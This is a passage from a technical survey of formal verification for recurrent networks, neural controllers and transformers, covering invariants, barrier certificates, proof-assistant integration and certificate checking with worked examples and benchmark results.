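Recurrent networks and controllers run repeatedly, unlike feedforward networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some numbers forward from each item to the next. A controller, such as one that drives a car, chooses an action that changes the car's situation, then reads the new situation as its next input. Both can run for any number of steps, so engineers again have to choose between unrolling and finding an invariant.

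### Five copies or one

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a recurrent network with a single memory unit. At step t the unit adds the input x(t) to its value from the previous step and applies a ReLU:

v(t) = max(0, v(t−1) + x(t)), with v(0) = 0

For example, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3. The claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

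Unrolling makes five copies of the unit and feeds each copy's output into the next. This produces a feedforward network with five inputs, which an ordinary network verifier can handle. Each copy adds at most 3, so the outputs are at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and the claim holds.

This case is easy, but the method scales badly. If one step of a network uses n ReLUs, k steps use kn, and the verifier may have to check up to 2^(kn) combinations of active and inactive units. Each further step multiplies this limit by 2^n.

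The alternative keeps one copy of the unit. It treats the stored value v(t−1) as an extra input, adds the step number t as another, and relates the two by an invariant:

v(t−1) ≤ 3(t−1)

This is total ≤ 100·i from the array sum with different numbers, and it needs the same two checks:

1. It holds at the start. When t = 1, the stored value is 0 and so is 3(t−1).
2. Every step preserves it. If v(t−1) ≤ 3(t−1) and x(t) ≤ 3, then v(t−1) + x(t) ≤ 3t. Since 3t is positive, max(0, v(t−1) + x(t)) ≤ 3t too, which is the invariant for the next step.

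The claim now follows from a single copy of the network. The output at step t is at most 3t, and t is at most 5, so the output is at most 15. A network verifier can carry out the second check and prove the claim, because each involves only one feedforward network.

The invariant holds at every step, but the proof still covers only five steps because the claim can fail at the sixth, where six inputs of 3 give 18. To show that the output stays below 3,001 for a thousand steps, unrolling would need a thousand copies of the unit, while the invariant would need only the same two small queries.

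### When the invariant is wrong

Jacoby and colleagues' tool, RnnVerify, looks for invariants of the form v(t−1) ≤ α(t−1) and uses binary search to find the rate α. A rate of 2 is too small and fails the second check, because an input of 3 at the first step gives 3, which is more than 2. The tool then raises the rate. A rate of 4 passes both checks but is too loose to prove the claim, because at step 5 it allows a stored value of 16, and an input of 0 then leaves the output at 16. In this case the tool lowers the rate.

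The values that make the proof fail at a rate of 4 cannot occur in the network, so they are not a counterexample. Four inputs of at most 3 add up to at most 12, so the network never stores 16 at that point. The invariant is too weak to exclude this state, as in the failed proof of the array sum. An engineer also could not replay the result, because it contains one input instead of five. If RnnVerify runs out of rates to try, the claim may be false, or it may be true but impossible to prove with a straight-line bound. Unrolling the network avoids this ambiguity because any solution the verifier finds includes an input for every step.

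Finding the rates gets harder when units feed each other. Take two units, as in another of Jacoby and colleagues' examples:

v(t) = max(0, v(t−1) + w(t−1) − x(t))

w(t) = max(0, w(t−1) − v(t−1) + x(t))

Suppose the candidate bounds are that v grows by at most 8 per step and that w stays at 0. The bound on v passes its check, but the bound on w is false, because w can reach 3 at the first step. Raising w's rate to 3 fixes its bound, but the bound on v then fails its check, because v could reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 at the third step, above the limit of 24. RnnVerify therefore uses an optimizer to choose all the rates in a layer together.

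Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on networks that identify a speaker from a recording. In one comparison, it settled a question about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, a tool that unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours. The comparison had to use a particularly small network because RNSVerify could not read the others.

RnnVerify was then run on six larger networks of about 220 neurons each, with 25 inputs per network and sequences of 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. For each query, the tool tried to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in the input could not lift the second most likely speaker above the first. It succeeded in 1,919 cases (67%), with a median time of about five seconds, and left the other 931 undecided.

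The speed is impressive, but the test conditions were easy for an invariant. The original recordings did not change over time, and each recurrent layer had at most eight memory units. Even so, the tool proved fewer queries as the sequences got longer, because its bounds keep growing with t while the real values level off. Unrolling might well have been better for the shortest undecided sequences, since it gives a definite answer whenever it finishes.

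### Unrolling a controller

A controller's next input depends on its surroundings as well as on its last action. If s(t) is the state of the system, π the network and f a model of the surroundings, then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))).

Each unrolled step therefore needs a copy of f as well as a copy of the network.

*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) applied bounded model checking to a standard control problem, in which a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole standing on it. Every 20 milliseconds, a network reads the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and outputs the force to apply to the cart. The researchers had no exact formula for the motion, so they approximated each step by ten smaller ones, which took more than 400 constraints.

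With a limit of 15 minutes, the solver handled three steps, or 0.06 seconds of balancing. Scheibler and colleagues then built the calculations for the cart and the network into the solver, so that it no longer had to search through every intermediate value. With this change, it computed which states the system might reach within 500 steps, or ten seconds of balancing, in 75 seconds. For a harder question that required reasoning backwards from a set of states, the longest run they reported was ten steps. They concluded that they could verify only "very basic safety properties".

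Another way to go deeper is to reuse work between steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, compute the exact set of states that the system can reach after one step, and start the next step from that set. They compared this with Reluplex, which had to start again each time the bound rose. Both had an hour for each of three controllers:

| Controller | Steps with reuse | Steps with Reluplex |
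|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (counterexample) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum controller was supposed to keep the pendulum above the horizontal, but it failed at step 51, so a check with a bound of 50 would have passed. All three systems had only two state variables and followed linear formulas. With more variables, exact sets quickly become unmanageable.

Most tools for larger systems compute a set that contains every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. The excess grows with each step because each set is computed from the previous one. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural controller for drug delivery, this growth is why such tools cannot give guarantees for unlimited time.

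### Proving that something good eventually happens

whiRL is a tool for checking controllers in computer networks. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that its first version used bounded model checking. It found violations, but it could prove important properties only under strong assumptions, such as that every run ends within a few steps. For their second version, they added k-induction and a search for invariants.

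The main example is Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network has 48 hidden neurons and 30 inputs: three measurements for each of the last ten decisions. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

Two of the properties they wanted to prove were liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. One says that if conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate. No finite run can violate this, because Aurora might always raise the rate at the next step. A violation has to be an infinite run. (A bounded check can still find one if the system returns to an earlier state without having raised the rate, since it could then go round the same loop forever.)

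To prove the property, whiRL 2.0 looks for k states in a row, starting anywhere, in which Aurora does not raise the rate:

T(s1,s2) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1),sk) ∧ ¬G(s1) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sk)

Here G(s) means that Aurora raises the rate in state s. If the formula has no solution, Aurora raises the rate at least once in any k consecutive decisions. This is stronger than the original property because it limits how long Aurora can go without raising the rate.

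With k = 2, the tool proved the property within seconds. The other liveness property requires Aurora eventually to lower its rate if conditions stay poor. Proving this needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Five copies of the network contain 240 ReLUs, which was a lot to verify in 2021, though today's verifiers would probably be faster. The tool also exploited the overlap between successive inputs, since each input drops the oldest of the ten sets of measurements and adds a new one.

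Aurora suited the method unusually well. Amir and colleagues wanted it to behave properly from any starting point, so they could not dismiss a solution just for starting in an odd state. They also let each new measurement take any value in the range that defined excellent or poor conditions, which spared them a detailed model of the internet. But "poor" covered only conditions in which data left the sender at least twice as fast as it arrived while delays stayed short.

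Proofs can also be informative about bad controllers. whiRL 1.0 had found cases in which DeepRM, a network that schedules computing jobs, failed to wait when no processors or memory were free. Amir and colleagues showed that these were not rare exceptions by proving that, whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the machines are.

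### Barrier certificates

Control engineers have their own form of inductive invariant for systems that run indefinitely. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number. In its simplest form it meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. B(s′) ≤ B(s) whenever the system goes from s to s′ in one step.

B(s) starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. B(s) ≤ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant.

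Suppose a controller reads a position s and changes it by −s/2, which halves its distance to zero at each step. The position starts within 1 of zero and must stay within 2. The function B(s) = |s| − 1 is a barrier certificate because it is at most 0 at the start, is above 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases when s is halved.

B is hard to find by hand for realistic systems, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. A verifier then checks the three conditions, and any state that violates one is added to the training data.

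Checking the certificate is the bottleneck. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods still rely heavily on SMT solvers, which work poorly on deep networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using α,β-CROWN, the leading network verifier, instead. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, with a fixed range for each variable, but the states with B(s) ≤ 0 usually don't form a box. Requiring the third condition throughout a surrounding box often makes a valid certificate fail. The remedy is to have the verifier prove that each state in the box either has B(s) > 0 or satisfies the condition.

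*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a method that trains on whole sets of states instead of sample points. Once training succeeds, the certificate is valid by construction and needs no separate check. The certificates in its comparison of network designs are tiny, with at most ten neurons per layer.

### Proving the rules first and the network second

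Engineers often already know which actions are safe. In that case, they can prove the rules for these actions once, without the network, and then check that the network's outputs follow them.

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for it. Users typically start with a control envelope, a description of all the actions that are allowed in each state. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the idea with a very simple car. The car is at position p, must keep p above 0, and can set its velocity v directly. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0, and the theorem is

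p > 0 and T > 0 → [(choose v with p + Tv > 0; drive for at most T seconds)*] p > 0

The star means that the car repeats the bracketed program any number of times, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 holds after every run. The invariant is p > 0. Between two decisions the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv, and both ends are positive, so every point between them is too. This argument covers every moment of the drive, whereas an unrolled model usually covers only the instants between steps.

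What remains is a question about one copy of the network, with no mention of time:

if p > 0 and the network outputs v, then p + Tv > 0.

If T is one second, a network that outputs −p/2 passes because p − p/2 is positive, but one that always outputs −1 fails at p = 0.5 because the car would end up at −0.5.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove in general that a system controlled by a neural network is safe for unlimited time if the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the envelope's invariant. Users supply the induction over time in KeYmaera X, and the network verifier checks the network's actions in all of those states.

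Real queries are harder than the one for the simple car. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight pieces, send the resulting linear queries to a network verifier, and test any counterexample against the exact formula.

Their main case study is a set of networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. Each has 270 ReLUs. Other researchers had already proved an envelope for this problem. The team considered aircraft approaching in level flight and treated each previous piece of advice as a separate case:

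| Previous advice | Result | Time for the full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 minutes |
| Six instructions to climb or descend | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

For the unsafe cases, the tool listed every region of inputs that broke the rules, between 5,259 and 49,428 of them. In one example, the network's instruction to the pilot changes from climb to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

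The two safety proofs leave out the advice "clear of conflict". When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found counterexamples for the two proven cases as well. They say a shortage of safe neural controllers is holding back further case studies.

### A car on the highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the same approach to a car that follows another in a single lane. A network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The invariant says that if both cars braked now, the follower would still stop at least one car length L behind:

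x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B)

Here x and v are the follower's position and speed, and b is the braking strength it can rely on. The front car has position x′, speed v′ and maximum braking strength B. If both drive at 30 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, each needs 90 metres to stop, so any gap beyond L is enough. If the follower can rely on only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres, and the gap has to be 22.5 metres longer. The envelope also allows for the distance the follower covers before its controller next runs.

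KeYmaera X checked the proof that this envelope prevents collisions on trips of any length in well under a minute. The networks did much worse:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs with the front car braking hard | 996 | 0 |
| Input regions that break the envelope's rules | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
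| Crashes found from those regions, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

The first network had rarely met an emergency stop in training, because the simulator's other cars seldom brake hard. For the second, Prebet and colleagues added random emergency stops and used a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons. It got through all 1,000 random runs without a crash, yet the verifier still found thousands of situations in which it crashed. (The rows about regions do not measure which network is worse, since the second query also covered traffic with up to three more cars.)

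A region where the rules are broken does not always lead to a crash, because the envelope is based on the worst the front car could do. In ordinary traffic that car usually keeps going, so the researchers had to run the simulator from a point in each region to find the real failures.

A monitor can use the envelope without any proof about the network. While the car drives, it compares each chosen action with the envelope and brakes if the action is not allowed. With this monitor, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with hard braking. For a single car in a lane, monitoring seems more practical than retraining until a proof succeeds. It is less attractive for systems with no obvious safe fallback action.

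*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes a tool that retrains a network until a verifier proves that it meets its property. The tool alternates between training and verification, measures how far the network is from meeting the property, and uses that measurement to adjust the training rewards.

### The model of the surroundings

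Every result about a controller relies on a description of what it controls, whether the researchers unrolled the system or used an invariant. Prebet and colleagues found that their written specification for a car did not match their simulator. In the specification, braking slowed the car, but in the simulator's default setting, "brake" lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up towards 15. The proof did not apply to that car, so they changed the simulator's settings and trained new networks.

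Even after that change, they found 221 simulated crashes in which the car braked as hard as it could from a state that had been proved safe. The error was in the simulator, which moved the cars in coarse time steps, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, though, the network's own choice of action still led to a crash.

Deductive proofs can reduce this dependence by leaving numerical values unspecified. The highway proof holds for any reaction time, car length and braking strength that satisfy a few inequalities, and the front car may accelerate or brake in any way within its limits. A bounded check can also let the surroundings vary, as whiRL did with Aurora's measurements, but every free choice enlarges a formula that already contains k copies of the network. Scheibler and colleagues fixed the physics of the cart and pole, so their results hold for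 that particular cart.

The highway proof still assumes that both cars stay in one lane, that neither reverses, and that the controller knows their positions and speeds. The query also treats the network as a mathematical function, which brings rounding problems.

Conditions can also change after deployment. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) takes a controller's barrier certificate that was valid for the original conditions and repairs it instead of training a new one. Checking the repaired certificate still requires a description of the new conditions, which may not be available in time, for example when a car has to brake on an icy road.

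## Putting network results inside a larger proof

In Teuber and colleagues' work on aircraft advice, KeYmaera X checked that any controller obeying the envelope is safe, and a network verifier checked whether the network obeys it. The researchers joined the two results by hand, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. No program checked that the network property was exactly the one the safety proof needed.

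A proof assistant could check the larger proof, but only if it can inspect every step. A network verifier that finds no counterexample usually reports that result without a proof, so the larger proof must either assume the result or include a separate proof of it. Daggitt and colleagues think assuming it is the practical choice for now. Other researchers have made a verifier output its proof steps, or have defined the network inside the proof assistant itself.

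### Why people don't prove it by hand

A reader can work out the invariant for the array sum from its code, because i counts the entries and total adds them up. Reading the weights of a trained network doesn't help in this way. A controller may read a distance and a speed, but the intermediate numbers it computes have no meaning that a person could use in a proof, so the proof has to rely on calculation, often over thousands or millions of cases.

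Proof assistants run neural network computations slowly. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs on which a small controller fails its stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the usual software for training networks. It took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long, in the proof assistant Lean, using a definition of 32-bit arithmetic that Lean can reason about.

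### Assuming the verifier's answer

Write N for the network, ψ for the property that the verifier proves about it, and Φ for the safety of the whole system. The proof then has two parts:

ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(the system with f as its controller).

The network verifier proves the first part, and the proof assistant proves the second. Because the second part is stated for any function f, the proof assistant never has to load the network's weights.

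Daggitt and colleagues' running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind. A sensor then reads the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change c in the velocity. The car must never leave the road, which, judging by the numbers, extends 3 units either side of the centre. The property ψ is:

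if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

A short induction shows why this is enough. Let p, v and w be the position, velocity and wind, and take as the invariant

|p| ≤ 3 and |p + v + w| < 2.

The sum p + v + w is where the car would be next if the wind stayed the same. The wind changes by at most 1, so the next position p′ is within 3 of the centre. The new sum is 2p′ − p + c. This is the expression in ψ with true positions in place of readings, and the sensor errors can change it by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Since ψ keeps the expression below 1.25 in size, the new sum is less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 in size, and the invariant still holds. If the car starts at rest in the middle with no wind, it therefore stays on the road for ever. The network verifier only has to check ψ, which involves one copy of the network.

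Vehicle is a small language for writing ψ once. Its compiler turns ψ into a penalty for training the network, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a file for a proof assistant. The first version could export only to Agda. The 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, an industrial prover used in finance. Each of the four exports takes fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle's compiler, plus a supporting library of about 180 to 1,700 lines.

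Vehicle's users write every condition as a true-or-false expression, but some proof assistants distinguish between conditions they can compute and statements that need a proof. Rocq, for example, can compute whether a given number is at most 0, but not whether a network it doesn't have behaves well on every input. Vehicle works out which kind each expression must be by running its type checker a second time with different rules. Daggitt and colleagues prove on paper that this translation preserves meaning, assuming the type checker is correct.

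In the Rocq file, the network is a function without a definition and ψ is an axiom. In Isabelle, ψ is an assumption of a "locale", a named block of theory, and theorems proved in the block hold only under that assumption. If someone wrote a property that no function can satisfy, every statement would become provable in Rocq, whereas in Isabelle this would happen only inside the block. Vehicle can also store a hash of the network file, so that Agda and Rocq can detect whether the network has changed since Marabou verified it.

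### From one dose to a whole treatment

The most demanding case study is a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. A network computes the dose from the concentration of the drug in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never go above a safe limit.

After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls away. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. The property of the network is then

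current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ limit.

The Rocq proof is by induction on the number of doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit so far and the device gives another dose. From then on the earlier doses only fade, so together they contribute at most what they did at that moment. The new dose adds at most its peak. By the property of the network, the total stays within the limit at every instant, not just when the device gives a dose.

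The proof takes about 1,200 lines and relies on existing Rocq libraries for derivatives and exponentials. The time of the peak depends on a logarithm and may be irrational, so Marabou uses decimal approximations, which are proved conservative in Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues trained the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, with Vehicle and verified it with Marabou.

Anyone who relies on such a theorem has to trust both Marabou and Vehicle's compiler. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant unlikely because the language is so small, but the files printed in their appendix give some reason for caution. In that version of the car example, the controller first rescales each reading x to (x + 4)/8. The Agda file contains this formula, but the Rocq file omits the brackets and has x + 4/8, which turns a reading of 2 into 2.5 instead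 of 0.75. This may be only a slip in the printed listing, but a Rocq proof could succeed with either formula because Rocq has no network to compare it with.

The exported dosing property also differs from the one in the theorem, because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit of 30, the exported version requires only that the dose be below 0.001. If the concentration were exactly at the limit, such a dose could push the peak about 0.00004 over it. That excess would not harm a patient, but it means the theorem's assumption doesn't strictly follow from the exported property.

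### Making the verifier write out its reasoning

Network verifiers are large programs that do a lot of floating-point arithmetic, and wrong answers keep turning up in the annual competition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, changed Marabou to also produce a certificate when it finds no counterexample, so that this result can be checked too.

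Their example is a network with two ReLUs in a row:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂)

The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Splitting on the ReLUs gives three cases:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, b₁ is at most 0. But b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
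- If both are active, f₁ = b₁ and b₂ is at least 0.

The last case needs a longer argument. It contains the equations

x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −2f₁ − b₂ = 0, b₁ − f₁ = 0.

Multiply them by −2, 1 and −2 and add the results. Both b₁ and f₁ cancel, which leaves

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

But the left side is at most −2 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0 = −2, so it can't be 0, and this case is impossible too.

The multipliers −2, 1 and −2 are the certificate for this case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The full certificate is a tree that records every split and the contradiction at the end of each branch. A checker confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU and that every branch does end in a contradiction.

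Whenever Marabou tightens the bounds on a variable, it updates one list of multipliers for the upper bound and one for the lower, so it doesn't have to store the thousands of intermediate steps. Some deductions involve a ReLU and don't follow from the equations alone. For example, if ReLU(b) is at most 5, then b is at most 5. The certificate records the rule used for each such deduction, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

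Isac and colleagues tested certificate production in Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties for each. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of the 180 questions. Producing certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than answering the original question. The true overhead was probably higher, because the team had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record proof steps. Marabou also simplifies each question before it starts recording, and the certificates don't cover that step.

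The certificates had more than 1.46 million branch ends, and the checker rejected 77 of them. It accepted the whole certificate for 97 of the 113 questions. The rejections probably came from rounding errors in Marabou, which certificates are meant to expose. A rejected branch may still be free of counterexamples, so the researchers propose passing it to an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic.

Certificates can also become very large, since the number of branches can double with every ReLU that the verifier splits. A different format is unlikely to prevent this in general, because if every true property of this kind had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

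### A checker with a proof of its own

Isac and colleagues wrote their checker in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, which can both run a program and prove theorems about it.

It treats every bound as a quantity that can't be negative. In the case where both ReLUs are active, these quantities include x₁ − 2, 1 − x₂ and b₂. The checker adds suitable multiples of them to the combined equation:

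(−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂) + 2(x₁ − 2) + 2(1 − x₂) + b₂ = −2

The first bracket equals 0 and none of the other terms can be negative, so the left side can't add up to −2. The checker only has to confirm that all the variables cancel and leave a negative number.

Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if such a combination exists, the equations and bounds have no solution, and neither does the linear part of the network question. This result covers the ends of the branches. They proved by hand that Marabou's multipliers can always be converted into such a combination. For the rest of the tree, they proved several facts, such as properties of the splits, but not yet that the whole checker is correct. They also found that their checker is more reliable than the C++ version but scales less well.

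### Defining the network in the proof assistant

A certificate of this kind is about equations that a program has extracted from a network. Using it to prove a theorem about a car or a patient still requires connecting those equations to the function in the theorem. Defining the network in the proof assistant makes it possible to state both results about the same object.

Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart represented trained networks in Rocq in 2019, and Achim Brucker and Amy Stell did so in Isabelle in 2023. Brucker and Stell's tools import a trained classifier and let users prove properties of it. According to Daggitt and colleagues, both projects and a similar one in Imandra had trouble scaling, and they supported only three kinds of operation, compared with about 3,500 in PyTorch.

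TorchLean is a much larger attempt, in Lean. A user writes a network in a style close to PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of operations, each with a mathematical definition. Programs that run, train or verify the network all refer to this graph. This avoids a common source of error, in which someone exports a network to another format and the verifier then interprets an operation differently from the software that runs it. (A robustness proof that assumes the wrong padding around an image is valid, but for a different network.)

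George and colleagues separate what they prove from what they check by running a program. The main theorems are:

- For a supported list of operations, interval bounds are sound. If the input lies in a given box, every value in the network lies within the range that TorchLean computes for it.
- The method that computes gradients for training gives the true derivative over the real numbers, provided that the rule for each operation is correct.
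- For a restricted class of programs, translation into the graph preserves meaning. There is no such theorem yet for every program a user might write.
- TorchLean's own definition of 32-bit arithmetic gives correctly rounded results for the basic operations, as long as nothing overflows.

TorchLean gets tighter bounds from external tools such as α,β-CROWN, which produce bounds for every operation in the graph. A program written in Lean recomputes each bound from the ones before it and, if the results match the tool's bounds, checks that the final bounds imply the property. TorchLean therefore doesn't rely on the optimizer that found the bounds being correct.

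In the benchmark tests, "verified" means that a program written in Lean accepted the bounds. This is weaker than a proof checked by Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, because the checking program used the processor's ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, which the kernel can't reason about. The benchmark results also rely on a Python script that converts the network and the property into a form that Lean can read. The proofs don't cover this script or code for graphics processors.

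Interval bounds in Lean settled none of 30 questions about networks that read handwritten digits. Linear bounds settled six, in 14 to 23 seconds overall. An external program settled 13 with better bounds, but George and colleagues count such results only after Lean has replayed them. In a separate test, Lean confirmed that a purely linear classifier, which has no ReLUs to split, was robust on 318 of 360 small images of digits, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each.

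### Which answer to build on

| | Vehicle with Marabou | Marabou's certificates | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be right besides the prover | Marabou and Vehicle's compiler | Marabou's preprocessing and the unproved parts of the checker | the conversion script and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, in the benchmark tests |
| Networks tested | 192 hidden units | 300 ReLUs, with the C++ checker | small digit classifiers |
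| Human effort | a proof about the whole system, about 1,200 lines for the dosing device | little for each new network | a definition and bounding rules for each new operation |
| Arithmetic | real numbers (fractions in Agda) | real numbers | real numbers for the network bounds, with separate theorems about 32-bit operations |

It is hard to justify assuming the verifier's answer for a network the size of ACAS Xu, because a certificate takes so little computation. But the leading verifiers can settle questions about networks with millions of parameters, and none of these projects has checked certificates for networks of that size. For these larger networks, a proof about the whole system has to assume the verifier's answer or do without it. An assumption is acceptable if it is visible in the theorem, as in Isabelle, where someone can later replace it with a proof. Daggitt and colleagues hope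 to do this by importing certificates from network verifiers, but they have not yet built the connection.

All the results about whole networks concern exact arithmetic, so none directly covers the rounded network that a car or a medical device would run. A larger proof can readily account for the rounding error, though. In the crosswind example, if rounding changes the controller's output by at most e, it is enough to verify the exact network against a limit of 1.25 − e instead of 1.25. TorchLean has theorems for deriving such a bound one operation at a time within its model of 32-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues leave open whether a particular processor and its software follow that model.

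## Whether either method can reach large language models

Network verifiers can settle many questions about image classifiers with a few million weights. Large language models have billions of weights, and people want to know different things about them, such as whether they are honest or will help someone cause harm.

Two problems make it hard to apply either method to large language models. The verification query grows with the number of weights and the length of the text, and nobody has a formula for honesty or harmlessness. Solving one problem would not solve the other.

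### Proofs about transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. Each layer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to take a weighted average.

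A ReLU network multiplies unknown numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies unknown numbers by each other. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. A verifier that works with linear formulas needs a linear upper limit on q × k, and two possible limits are q and k. If both numbers are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but either limit gives 0.5. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two limits and lets an optimizer choose the proportions, much as α,β-CROWN chooses slopes for ReLUs. On six-layer transformers that judge whether a review is positive, this method proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as an older method could. On one set of reviews, it took an average of 16 minutes per problem instead of 11 seconds.

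Softmax is also hard to verify, because every weight depends on every score. Given a range for each of K scores, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that the worst case puts every score at one end of its range, and that a tool has to try only K + 1 of the 2^K combinations. For small image models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, this raised the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust from 20% to 78%, with each pixel free to change by 0.03. For models that classify all ten digits, the share was only 1.2%.

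In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied verification to part of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Other researchers had found two attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) in its first layer that attend to an earlier copy of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token if every number in the embeddings could shift by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

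| | Model | Property | Inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | one to six layers | same verdict on a review | one word's embedding changes slightly | 3 seconds to 16 minutes on average |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | small image classifiers | same digit | each pixel changes by up to 0.03 | under 0.1 seconds in selected tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 and 355 million weights | a head attends most to the same token | all embeddings shift by up to 0.002 | about 45 minutes per sample for the larger model |

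Zhang and colleagues' results are weaker for deeper layers and the network's output than for the first layer. The strict formula for one error term gives loose bounds, so they normally estimate the term from samples and, for GPT-2, double the estimate. They found no counterexamples, but bounds that rely on this doubled estimate are not proven.

The input regions are also hard to interpret. A shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, by Zhang and colleagues' calibration, so a region of that size contains no other sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a region around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words.

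*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights. That may happen, but the GPT-2 results are still far from it.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

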